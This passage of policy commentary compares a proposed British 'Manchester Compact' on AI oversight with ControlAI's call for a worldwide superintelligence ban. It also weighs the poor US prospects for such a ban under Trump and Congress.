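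Burnham wants an international agreement on AI before the dedicated AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain would pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027.

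The compact shares ControlAI's aim of keeping humans in control, and its disclosure and independent checks could prepare the way for inspections. But it is a set of principles, with no prohibition or limit on training. ControlAI's draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, with verification and enforcement, and to hold a ministerial meeting on it every six months. If ControlAI is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, a promise to keep humans in control implies a promise not to build one. The campaign's best opportunity in 2027 may be to get governments to put that second promise in writing.

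Even a modest version of the plan would be harder to get adopted in the US. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, despite support from several employees of AI companies. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, including some from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In early November, he accepted the idea of "guardrails" if they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

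That position rules out a regulator with the power to refuse licences and shut down models. Unless Trump's view changes, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass such a law before January 2029. ControlAI forecast in 2024 that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.
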